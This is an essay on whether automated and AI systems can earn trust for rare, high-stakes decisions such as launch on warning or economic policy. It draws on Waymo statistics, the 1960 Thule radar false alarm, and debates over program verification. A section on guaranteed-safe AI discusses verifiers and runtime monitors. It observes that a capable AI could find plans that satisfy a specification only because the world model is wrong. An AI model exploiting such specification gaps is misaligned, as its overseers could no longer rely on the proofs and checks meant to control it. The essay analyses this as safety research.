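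Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has since built a record on that scale. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same types of vehicle, on the same types of road and in the same places, based on police crash reports and state mileage figures. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, the study found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians.

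The study tested only outcomes common enough for statistics at 56.7 million miles, which excluded deaths. At national rates, human drivers would have had fewer than one death over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would have meant little. The human group also included older cars without modern safety equipment, although this does not seem to explain much of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims even when compared with only the newest human-driven cars.

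Waymo's more recent figures, which may not have had the same scrutiny, cover more than 220 million miles up to March 2026. EVwire reports that Waymo had 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, or 45 fewer. This implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 48. With three observed crashes, the upper 95% limit on the expected number is about eight, far below 48, so chance can't account for the difference.

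Smaller parts of the record are much weaker evidence. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that Waymo drove more than 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash, while typical drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. But a driver only as safe as those typical drivers would have had about a 30% chance of the same result, since exp(−1.2) is about 0.30.

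Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week by spring 2026, so it has probably passed RAND's requirement of 275 million miles by now. But that figure applies only if nobody has died, and a single fatal crash would raise it to about 435 million. The results also apply only where the cars drive, which is on urban roads mapped in advance, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026). And Waymo keeps changing its software, so some of the miles were driven by programs it no longer uses.

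### Twenty decisions

A government might face a serious financial crisis or a missile warning only a few times in a generation. For such decisions, we count cases instead of hours. If a system has a chance p of getting each decision wrong, its chance of getting n decisions right in a row is (1 − p)^n. With twenty decisions, this falls to 5% when p is about 14%. So after twenty successes in a row, we can be 95% confident only that the system fails less than 14% of the time. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 299 successes without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% would take almost 3,000.

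The Bayesian calculation is no more comforting. After twenty correct decisions, an observer who began by treating every value of p as equally plausible would give the next decision a 21/22 chance of being right, or about 95%. The same observer would give only a 51% chance that the next twenty would all be right.

Whether 14% is tolerable depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose three programs have each made twenty decisions without a mistake. The harms in this table are invented round numbers.

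| What the program decides | Harm from one mistake | Expected harm per decision at a 14% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| When to grit a town's roads | £50,000 | £7,000 |
| How to adjust a benefit paid to a million people | £200 each, or £200 million | £28 million |
| Whether to fire on a missile warning | 10 million deaths | 1.4 million deaths |

The 14% is only an upper bound, and any of these programs might be perfect. The town can reasonably take the chance, because it can tolerate a mistake and another winter will provide more evidence. The benefit program would need a longer record, or a trial on fewer people. Lowering the missile program's bound to one expected death per warning would require showing that it fails less than once in ten million warnings, which would take about 30 million warnings handled correctly. The twenty it has handled may also all have been false alarms, in which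 case a program that never fired would have the same perfect record.

Rarity helps in one respect, because a system that seldom decides has few chances to fail. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a month and testers could check each case in a tenth of a second, they could establish extreme reliability in 16 days. But they would need about 14 million test cases with known right answers, and nobody has 14 million realistic financial crises with agreed solutions. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, made a similar point about simulation, which allows much longer tests but leaves testers to worry about whether they can trust the simulator and the source of the right answers.

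### What else counts as evidence

Nobody judges a system only by its record, so these calculations may seem unfair. Engineers trust a new bridge before much traffic has crossed it because they understand the materials and have made it stronger than it needs to be. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. Software offers less of this assurance, because a program can handle two similar inputs correctly and fail on one that lies between them.

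The makers' past success is also evidence, though probably less than it seems. If a company has completed ten projects to the required standard and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the same Bayesian reasoning gives a one-in-twelve chance that its next project will fall short. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered a system supported by both a good development process and a long test without failures. Combining the two raises confidence, but not dramatically.

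Some systems allow stronger claims than others. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 2011 to readers who said they had set a fixed numerical limit, noting that a reactor protection system might have only a few lines of code, while air traffic control depends on huge networks of software. They also distinguished evidence that a program rarely fails from evidence that it has no faults at all. If good design and checking justify 90% confidence that a program is perfect, it has at least a 90% chance of running for any length of time without failing. This is an exception to the even-chance result, but it leaves a 10% chance that the program has faults. It also requires a definition of "perfect",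 which is easier to write for a reactor shutdown than for an economic policy.

Near misses and minor failures help because they happen more often. Waymo's minor crashes provided useful evidence long before there were enough serious ones, but estimating serious failures from minor ones is risky. In Waymo's figures to March 2026, crashes that set off an airbag were 82% lower than for human drivers and serious crashes were 94% lower, so serious crashes were rarer relative to airbag crashes than they are for humans. Another system might have fewer small accidents than humans but more disasters. Somebody also has to recognise a near miss and report it fully, which the crew flying Lion Air's 737 MAX the day before it crashed did not do.

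Designers can also reduce how much reliability they need to prove. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needs better protection than that, its designers must add a separate safety mechanism. A government could similarly limit what a program controls, so that a failure rate the government can demonstrate would be low enough.

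The same arithmetic would have kept modern airliners on the ground, which is a problem for anyone who uses it to argue against delegation. The committee that wrote aviation's software standard set no failure rates because it found no method of estimating them that it could trust. *Design for Validation* quotes a British regulator admitting that his authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, an airliner that depends on its computers to fly. Regulators approved it anyway on weaker evidence, and its safety record came later. They could learn from experience because they can ground an airliner after a crash, but a country that let a program respond to missile warnings might not survive the program's first mistake.

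## Can a proof or a simulation replace experience?

Nobody can wait for 30 million missile warnings to find out whether a program handles them correctly. Its makers could instead prove mathematically that it works, or run it through millions of simulated attacks. Both methods can produce evidence quickly, but both rely on someone's description of the world, which may leave out something important. In October 1960 an American warning system raised a false alarm because its designers had not accounted for radar echoes from the moon.

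### The moon over Thule

The United States built the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of giant radars beginning with a station at Thule in Greenland, to get at least 15 minutes' warning of Soviet missiles crossing the Arctic. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Force asked in 1957 for a system that would reject signals from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but the requirements it lists do not mention the moon. The omission is understandable, because only a few years earlier people had thought it remarkable to receive any radar echo from the moon, as the Pentagon's research directorate noted (DDRE, 1961).

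Thule began operating on 1 October 1960. Money was short, so it opened without the tracking radar that would have helped to weed out false alarms. Four days later the moon rose into one of its beams. A radar works out an object's distance from the time its echo takes to return. That time is about a thirtieth of a second for a missile 3,000 miles away and about two and a half seconds for the moon. By the time the moon's echo arrives, the radar has sent many more pulses, so the echo can look like a newer pulse returning from something much closer.

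Accounts of what followed differ. In *The Moon and Nuclear War*, Wright (2015) says that the radar reported a massive attack with 99.9% certainty, and that some sources describe a calm check while others describe panic. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes "a frantic flap" spreading over the continent. Gene McManus (1996), a technician who arrived at Thule later, says in his memoir *BMEWS* that the North American air defence command, NORAD, shut the doors of its Cheyenne Mountain bunker for hours. That can't be right, because NORAD had not yet moved into the mountain.

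The best source is probably a once-secret history written for the Pentagon, *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975). It reports that the station misidentified the echoes as a potential missile threat, but the system predicted no impact points. NORAD and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, both treated the alarm as false. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) also reports that people quickly understood the mistake. So the world was probably not close to war that day, though it might have been if a program had been authorized to respond. Engineers then added a device that shifted the receivers' frequency every second and a half whenever the moon was due to rise, so that its late echoes no longer registered.

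### What a proof compares

Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher at Xerox, wrote *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. He used the Thule alarm to explain what a proof about a program can establish, and concluded that proving the 1960 system correct would not have prevented the alarm.

Before people write a program, they have to decide which features of the world it will take into account. Smith calls this selection a model. Some traffic lights, for example, work from a model in which traffic consists of large pieces of metal, so they do not respond to bicycles. Every model leaves things out, because nobody could compute with everything. Programmers then describe the task twice in the model's terms. The specification describes what should happen, such as a van delivering milk to every store by the shortest route, and the program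 gives the steps for doing it, turn by turn. A proof of correctness compares these two descriptions.

Smith's example is a factoring program whose specification is to take a number C and produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The program tries pairs until it finds one that works, so one can prove in a sentence that any answer it gives satisfies the specification. Someone then enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The program will return 1 and the number itself whatever number is entered, and the proof is still valid.

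The programmer can change the specification so that neither A nor B may be 1. But −1 and −14 satisfy that version. If she then requires whole numbers greater than 1, she gets 2 and 7, but the program will search forever when someone enters 13, which has no such factors. She has to notice each of these problems herself, because a proof can only show that the program matches the specification she wrote.

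The factoring program goes wrong because its specification does not match what the programmer wanted, and she can discover this by running it once. At Thule, the model did not match the world. The program and any specification for it would both have left out the moon, so a proof that they agreed would have succeeded. Smith thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call such a result correctness, and proposed the name "relative consistency" instead.

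More care would help, but Smith doubted that anyone could write down everything that matters. He imagined ordering a refrigerator under a contract that specified its temperature, power consumption, cost and volume. A cold plastic bag might meet those terms, and so might a refrigerator that fires projectiles when someone opens the door. People reading a contract fill such gaps with common sense, which programs of the time did not have.

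Smith still valued proofs, because trying to construct one forces people to spell out their model and often exposes bugs. He also thought that models suit relatively regular subjects, such as flight paths into an airport, better than conflict negotiations. He believed that people face the same problem as computers, since they also reason from partial models. He was as uneasy about a person deciding within seconds to annihilate Europe as about a computer doing so, and he suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

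### Parnas and the missile shield

In 1985 the United States was considering a missile defence that would depend on software nobody could try out. Two years earlier, President Reagan had called for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), often called Star Wars, would have had to detect thousands of missiles, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons at its targets.

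David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on military aircraft for more than eight years, resigned in June 1985 from the panel advising on SDI's computing. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight essays he sent with his resignation. He argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust this system, though he did not object to defence work in general.

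One of his reasons was that nobody knew what the targets would look like. Programmers have to assume certain characteristics of the enemy's missiles to decide how the software will recognise them, how often it will take readings and how it will filter out noise. The enemy could change some of those characteristics on the day of the battle. It would also be attacking the defence, so the programmers could not predict which sensors, computers and communication links would still be working.

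A realistic test of missile-defense software would have needed a nuclear attack. Parnas pointed out that the armed forces retest aircraft software on the ground and in the air after even a minor change, and that bugs still turn up in combat. Programmers then fix them, and some had flown by helicopter to Navy ships to do so. Trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. Parnas thought that software became reliable only through such repairs, and a missile war would be over before anyone could make any.

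He also worried about the load on the computers. An interceptor that fires late is useless, so the system would have to finish its calculations by fixed deadlines. Engineers usually meet such deadlines by calculating the heaviest possible load in advance and scheduling the work around it. But SDI's load would depend on what the enemy sent, and nobody could confidently predict the worst case.

Parnas considered whether proofs could make up for the missing tests. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, while Smith quotes an estimate of at least 10 million lines for SDI. Parnas's more basic objection was that nobody had the information to write a specification worth proving a program against. He wrote that even if someone gave him a proof, he would not know what it meant.

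### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who had clashed with Weizenbaum over machine therapists in 1976, thought that critics of SDI were presenting a political opinion as computer science. In *Statement on SDI* (1985), he argued that no principle of computer science prevents people from writing 10 million or 100 million correct lines of code, and he cited AT&T's telephone switching program as a success. In an earlier draft, *Computing for SDI* (1985), he wrote that the program had worked when AT&T turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. He put its size at nearly 50 million lines in one draft and about 10 million instructions in the other, so the example needs some caution.

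For situations too dangerous to create, McCarthy proposed simulated environments harsher than the real one and computer-checked proofs about parts of the program. He also thought an imperfect defence could deter an attack. In a December version of the *Statement on SDI* (1985), he argued that software had caused far fewer failures than hardware in earlier programmes, but admitted that this was an impression from reading newspapers.

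Later work on verification has shown that McCarthy was right about size. But *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002) notes that Parnas said his argument did not depend on size. The telephone network is also an easier case. Callers are not trying to defeat it, and engineers can repair it, as they had to in January 1990, when a mistake in a software update disrupted AT&T's long-distance service for about nine hours.

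Another member of the panel, the computer architect Charles Seitz, debated Parnas at MIT in 1985. Seitz argued that engineers could make the software manageable by dividing it into a hierarchy of modules. Bowyer summarizes the debate as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it." This simplifies both positions, but Seitz's plan does not address the problem of unknown targets.

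Henry Spencer, a programmer at the University of Toronto, gave a better reply to Parnas in *Predicting system reliability* (1991). He pointed out that nobody tests an airliner in the worst conceivable turbulence or a building in a once-a-century wind. Engineers extrapolate from milder tests, and he suspected that people who demand a worst-case test often just want to cancel the project. He was right that demanding complete testing would rule out too much, but extrapolation is riskier for software than for buildings, as one of his own examples shows. An operating-system bug appeared only when an interruption fell within a window of about a ten-millionth of a second, and engineers found it only because a nightly batch of jobs happened to overload the machines.

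Parnas's argument is also weaker when the threat is smaller. Bowyer suggests that a system facing a handful of missiles might have enough spare capacity to provide a safety margin. Its makers would still need to know what they were shooting at. Bowyer describes an investigation into a contractor's software for telling warheads from decoys. The reviewers found that the programs worked properly, provided that the Pentagon was right about which warheads and decoys an enemy would use.

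Parnas made a strong case that nobody could have justified high confidence in SDI before a war. McCarthy's point about deterrence limits what follows from that. A missile that gets past a shield would also have got through without one, so a government might reasonably build a shield it only half trusts, as long as it doesn't take more risks because of it. A program that can launch nuclear missiles needs more trust than that, because a mistaken launch would start a war that would not otherwise have happened.

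### Why Thompson asked for general intelligence

Henry Thompson, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, addressed launch on warning in *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (1985). He noted that societies train and evaluate doctors, pilots and judges before letting them act unsupervised, and asked what the equivalent would be for a machine.

The makers cannot field-test a program for rare emergencies with terrible consequences, so they would have to use simulations. Thompson objected that a simulation uses the same categories as the specification. Suppose the designers describe every object in the sky by its speed, height and direction. Their simulator will then generate objects that differ only in those properties. The program may classify a billion of them perfectly, but the test will not reveal whether the designers should have included another property.

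A thermostat does not raise this worry, because it responds only to temperature, which is plainly almost always all that matters in deciding whether to run the furnace. If it fails, someone is cold for a while. Blind landing is harder, because it's easy to think of "But what if…" doubts, and Thompson believed this was partly why people took it for granted that a pilot should supervise. In launch on warning, almost anything might matter, including the state of international relations and the position of the moon.

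Thompson also considered how much harm a failure could do. He believed that the controls in the great East Coast blackout of 1965 had worked as specified and still done the wrong thing. He still thought that automating the power grid was probably worth the risk, because it had a good record and its failures were unlikely to kill many people. But he judged the risk intolerable for launch on warning.

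His claim about simulation is too strong as a general rule. People who build a simulator for another purpose may include something the designers forgot, as an astronomer's model of the sky would have included the moon. Engineers can also correct a simulator by comparing it with reality, as they can for automatic landing. A good simulator therefore contains a lot of past experience. For nuclear war there is hardly any experience to include, and even a separate team might omit the same things as the designers, just as Knight and Leveson's student programmers made the same mistakes as one another.

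Thompson thought that no specification could cover every such case, so he concluded that any complex task with a serious effect on people needs something close to human general intelligence. By this he meant the ability to take into account something that is normally irrelevant. In Smith's account of Thule, for example, the officers considered that tensions were not especially high, that the radar was new, and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. An engineer would have no reason to include Khrushchev's travel plans in a radar's specification.

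But Thompson also thought that nobody could reliably test for this ability. An examiner who writes a surprise into a test already has a category for it, so the test covers only surprises that somebody has thought of. He observed that examiners mostly don't test human candidates for it. They check that a doctor knows medicine and assume she has ordinary good sense, because people generally do. He was unwilling to bet his life on a machine that had only passed for human in conversation. The only test he would trust was whether the machine could pass as human in everyday life.

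### Does general-purpose AI change his conclusion?

Thompson expected general-purpose systems only in the "unforeseeably distant future". AI models can now discuss radar, astronomy and diplomacy in the same conversation, and many people would have trouble telling a short chat with one from a chat with a person. A model given a description of the Thule alarm might well respond with questions about where the moon and Khrushchev were. So narrowness, which ruled out the machines of 1985, is no longer a reason to rule out every machine.

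Accounts of Thule are public, so a model tested on the incident may have learned about it in training, and a good answer would be weak evidence of how it would handle a surprise that nobody has written about. Exam results are also weaker evidence of a model's judgment outside the exam than of a doctor's. When a doctor passes her exams, we can infer what else she probably understands from long experience with other people. An AI model can pass the same exams and then make a mistake that no doctor would.

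A general machine is also harder to trust than the thermostat, because no one can list everything it might respond to. It might allow for the moon, but it might also act on a forged message or an irrelevant coincidence. Thompson would probably accept that some machines now have much of the flexibility he asked for, but he would still have no test that justified letting one of them launch missiles.

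### Fetzer and the angry letter

The philosopher James Fetzer made a related argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), which caused an uproar. He distinguished an algorithm, which is an abstract procedure, from a program running on a physical machine. Mathematicians can prove things about algorithms, but a running program is a chain of physical causes, and people can learn what those causes do only by observation and experiment. A proof therefore cannot guarantee how a real computer will behave.

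A program with a flawless proof can still produce wrong answers if the chip running it is faulty, as users of Intel's new Pentium learned in 1994. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, multiplying the result by 3,145,727 and subtracting the product from 4,195,835 should give 0, but a faulty Pentium gave 256.

Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson, called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter to the journal that had published it. They complained that he was attacking a view nobody in the field held, since researchers knew that proofs do not cover broken hardware. Fetzer could point to Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, who had written in 1969 that people could in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. But Hoare said in the same paper that the reliability of the electronics would limit confidence in the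 results.

Much of the quarrel was therefore about how researchers advertised their work. Fetzer was right about what a proof covers, but the gap he described is the easier one to deal with. Manufacturers make millions of identical chips and can test them heavily, and a computer with a spare chip can keep working when one fails. The gap Smith described is wider because it includes everything outside the computer. Smith had said that there was no theory of how models relate to the world. Fetzer replied persuasively that empirical science deals with this relation by comparing a model's predictions with what happens. But confidence in the model then has to come from experience, which proofs were supposed to replace.

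### What verification has achieved

Researchers have since verified programs much longer than a few hundred lines. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia reported a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. A kernel is the part of the system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and a computer checked it. The project took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Testing had already found 16 mistakes in the code, and the verification found another 144.

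Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France did something similar for CompCert, a compiler. Compilers translate programs into instructions for a processor, and they sometimes mistranslate. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) tested compilers on huge numbers of randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs. After about six years of computer time, they had found no mistranslations in the verified parts of CompCert. These tests are impressive evidence that proofs work.

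The faults that people still find in verified software tend to lie outside the proof, where Smith would have looked. Yang and colleagues did find a few there in CompCert. In one case, the compiler's description of a processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. In 2018 researchers disclosed two weaknesses, Meltdown and Spectre, that let attackers read secret data from the side effects of instructions a processor runs before confirming that it should. The hardware model behind seL4's proofs left out those side effects, so seL4's developers had to add protection. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 bugs in three verified systems, all in the specifications, the verification tools or the unverified code that connected each system to its surroundings.

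These results suggest that a proof can almost eliminate one kind of mistake. McCarthy deserves credit for expecting this when most proofs covered toy programs. But seL4 and CompCert were unusually well suited to proof. The C language and the processor's instructions are human inventions with written definitions, so a model of them can be nearly complete. We have no comparable definitions from which to model an economy or an enemy's war plan.

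### Proofs about AI and the world

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that using proofs is the only way to control machines more capable than people. Proofs are attractive partly because they are easy to check, even when they are hard to find. People could let an AI system they don't trust write the proof, then check it with a small program they do trust.

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the idea more fully in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They propose a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Suppose an AI system schedules a country's power stations. The world model would describe the power lines, the stations and the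 range of likely demand. The specification might require that no line carries more than its limit. The AI would submit each schedule with a proof, and the schedule would take effect only if the verifier accepted the proof. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme that takes this approach.

The proposal avoids one serious difficulty because nobody has to prove anything about the AI's inner workings. Checking a schedule is much easier than checking the system that produced it. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, but each network had only 300 artificial neurons. A general-purpose AI model has billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can say what each one should do.

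The phrase "relative to the world model" is a concession to Smith's point. Suppose a proof establishes that a plan causes serious harm with probability at most ε if the model is right, and that the model is wrong in some way that matters with probability δ. The total chance of harm is then at most ε + δ. If ε is one in a billion and δ is one in a hundred, this limit is slightly more than one in a hundred, and improving the proof will barely lower it. People can reduce δ only by checking the model against the world, and a record of such checks without failures has the same limits as evidence as any other record without failures.

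Andrew Dickson (2024) makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that strong guarantees about the physical world would need far more detailed models and far more current measurements than anyone has or is likely to get soon, especially where human bodies and minds are involved. A capable AI system could make the problem worse, because it searches through many plans for one that meets the specification, and some plans will pass only because the model is wrong about them. Smith's factoring program returned 1 and 14 because that was the first answer that satisfied its specification. A more powerful search would find answers of this kind that nobody had anticipated.

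Supporters of the approach know that models are incomplete, and they have two main replies. The first is to make the model cautious. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose a system that weighs many theories of the world and blocks an action if a plausible but pessimistic theory predicts harm. This should help when people know roughly what they are unsure about. But the guarantees assume that the true theory is among the candidates, so a list of theories about missiles, meteors and aurora would not have been enough at Thule.

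The other reply is to keep checking the model while the system runs. If observations stop matching the model, the AI hands over to a simpler controller or stops. This seems to be the best answer to Smith, and the Thule alarm supports it. McManus writes that the angles, speeds and frequency shifts of the moon's echoes did not fit those of a real attack. His account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the official history's statement that the system predicted no impact points. A monitor might therefore have rejected the signals as unlike any missile, even though its designers had never thought of the moon.

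Such a monitor can detect a departure only in something it measures, and it needs a safe fallback. A power grid can return to its usual controllers with some loss of efficiency. For a program that responds to missile warnings, the obvious fallback is not to fire. That would have been right in 1960, but an enemy who knew the rule could try to stop the program from firing by making a real attack look strange.

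## How does steering a society differ from flying an aircraft?

An automatic landing system has an agreed goal. It flies through air that behaves the same whatever anyone predicts about it, and if it fails, other aircraft keep flying. A program that steered a society would have none of these advantages, even if its software were flawless. These differences support premise 3 of the argument, that evidence of competence is missing or weak even for taxes and benefits, which governments adjust every year.

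### Disagreement about the goal

Everyone on board an aircraft wants it to land safely, but governments have to choose between goals that people rank differently, and combining those rankings may not produce an answer.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hospitals | Schools | Tax cut |
| Ben | Schools | Tax cut | Hospitals |
| Cleo | Tax cut | Hospitals | Schools |

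Ana and Cleo prefer hospitals to schools, Ana and Ben prefer schools to a tax cut, and Ben and Cleo prefer a tax cut to hospitals. Whatever the government picks, a majority would rather have something else. If the three vote on two options and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result. A program told to follow the majority would have to keep switching policies or use an extra rule that its programmers chose.

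The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other ways of combining rankings can't escape this kind of trouble. No method can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for society while meeting three conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks higher for society too; society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two; and no single person's preferences always prevail.

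The theorem allows for votes that don't end in a cycle. For example, three voters choosing a tax rate will not produce a cycle if each likes a rate less the further it is from their favourite. The theorem also covers only rankings. A planner who knows how well off each policy would make each person can compare policies consistently in many ways, but somebody still has to choose which way to use.

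Suppose policy A gives three people incomes of £16,000, £100,000 and £100,000, and policy B gives each of them £49,000. One reasonable formula takes the square root of each income as that person's wellbeing, because extra money matters more to the poor, and adds up the results. In thousands of pounds, A scores 4 + 10 + 10 = 24 and B scores 7 + 7 + 7 = 21, so A is better. Another reasonable formula counts only the poorest person's income, which is £16,000 under A and £49,000 under B, so B is better.

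Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) ran into the same problem in *The AI Economist* when they compared tax systems in a simulated economy. One measure averaged people's wellbeing, with more weight on those with low incomes, and the other multiplied equality by productivity. A tax formula from economic theory always beat a simplified US federal income tax on the first measure, but often lost to it on the second.

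People disagree about what makes a policy good, which weakens the comparison with flight. Passengers would all judge a thousand landings by the same standard, but a thousand policy decisions count as successes only under whichever formula someone chose. Human governments face the same disagreement, so it doesn't show that people would govern better than a computer.

### People adjust to the policy

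Suppose a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, but would protect any houses already there. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, point out that people who know this will build, because they can count on dams and levees afterwards. Each decision to protect the houses is sensible when the government makes it, but the flood plain ends up with the houses the government didn't want. An autopilot landing an aircraft doesn't face this problem, because the wind doesn't depend on what the autopilot will do next.

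In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that success in forecasting an economy is no evidence that a set of equations can predict the effects of a new policy. Forecasters fit their equations to past behaviour, which depended partly on what people expected from the government. When the policy changes, people revise their expectations, and the old equations stop working. Lucas thought the short-term forecasts of his time were good, partly because forecasters kept adjusting their equations for recent errors.

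A simplified economy shows what can go wrong. Let u be unemployment, x inflation and xᵉ the inflation people expect, all in percent, and suppose that

u = 5 + 0.5(xᵉ − x).

Suppose people have long expected 2% inflation, and in years when it happened to reach 4%, unemployment fell from 5% to 4%. A program that learned from these records would predict that permanent inflation of 6% would bring unemployment down to 3%. At first it would be right, but once people came to expect 6% inflation, unemployment would go back to 5% and inflation would still be 6%.

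Kydland and Prescott argued that even a planner who knows the equation can do badly by choosing the best policy each year. Suppose the planner measures harm as u + x²/16, where u is the unemployment rate and x is the inflation rate, both in percent. If people expect no inflation and the planner keeps it at zero, unemployment is 5% and the harm is 5. Creating 4% inflation instead would cut unemployment to 3% and the harm to 4. The planner's best choice is 4% whatever people expect. People work this out and expect 4%, so unemployment returns to 5% and the harm rises to 6. A planner who could not depart from zero inflation would have kept the harm at 5.

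Kydland and Prescott set out to show that control theory, the mathematics engineers use to steer physical systems, could also be used to steer an economy. They concluded instead that it could not if people form rational expectations. They admitted that economists still disagreed about whether people do. Keynesian economists who later looked for such shifts in behaviour thought that most of the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s had other causes. The critique identifies a way a planner can fail, but the size of the problem has to be measured case by case.

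It also offers some support for using computers, because the remedy is to commit to a rule, and programs are good at following rules. But a government can rewrite a program about as easily as it can break a promise, so people would believe the rule only if they already trusted the government not to change the program.

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control, an idea that became known as Goodhart's law. English ambulance services, for example, once had a target of reaching most life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and the records of some services showed a suspicious number of arrivals just inside the limit. A program that judged the services by those records would have overestimated how quickly patients were getting help. Aircraft instruments can also be wrong, but nobody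 on the ground has a reason to distort their readings.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A program can affect people just by publishing a forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and so turn out wrong. But in 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that if the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast changes, at least one forecast will come true even after everyone has reacted to it.

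A program can sometimes find that forecast by repeatedly using the latest actual travel time as its next forecast. Suppose an app forecasts the travel time on a bypass, and each extra minute in the forecast deters enough drivers to cut the actual time by half a minute. If the forecast is f minutes, the trip takes 45 − 0.5f minutes. A forecast of 20 minutes attracts so many drivers that the trip takes 35. The app then forecasts 35, and the trip takes 27.5. When it forecasts 27.5, the trip takes 31.25. The forecasts soon settle near 30, which is correct because a forecast of 30 minutes leads to a 30-minute trip.

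If drivers react three times as strongly, the trip takes 75 − 1.5f minutes. A forecast of 30 would still be correct. But if the app starts at 20 and then forecasts whatever the last trip took, the trips take 45 minutes, then 7.5, then almost 64, each further from 30 than the one before.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues developed this into a general theory of machine learning in 2020, called performative prediction. They proved that repeated retraining settles down if εβ/γ is less than 1, where ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β how strongly a change in the data affects the training, and γ how sharply the training loss rises as a model departs from the best fit. In the traffic example, β and γ can both be set to 1, and ε is 0.5 for the calm drivers and 1.5 for the jumpy ones.

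A more recent result is more favourable to machine decisions. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proves that suitably restrained retraining can converge even when the model has a very large influence on its own data. The proof requires some part of the outcome to be independent of the model, as a product's quality may be independent of its ranking in a shop. Some economic outcomes probably meet this condition. For example, a harvest depends partly on rain, which the ministry of agriculture's predictions don't affect.

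But a forecast about people can change what they do, whereas an autopilot's altitude reading can't move the ground. A forecast can therefore come true without being good for anyone. If a trusted program announced that all the depositors at a bank would empty their accounts this week, they would rush to do so. If it announced that none would, few would have a reason to. Either forecast might come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which means finding patterns in how people behave, from steering, which means pushing people toward behaviour the program can predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor's stated probabilities can match what happens, even after people react to them, while its expected loss is as high as possible. So a program's good forecasting record may partly reflect its power over people.

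### When everything fails together

An aircraft crash usually involves only one aircraft. Even when regulators grounded every 737 MAX, airlines had other aircraft to fly. But a country has only one tax system at a time, so it has no other to use if that one fails.

Suppose a thousand towns each use their own program to distribute emergency aid, and each program has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. About ten will fail every year, and the other towns can help and learn from the mistakes. If all the towns share one program with the same 1% chance, the average is still ten failures a year, but most years will have none, and about once a century all thousand towns will fail together. The shared program would also have about a 90% chance of a perfect record over its first ten years, so it would look safer than the separate programs while people were deciding whether to rely on it.

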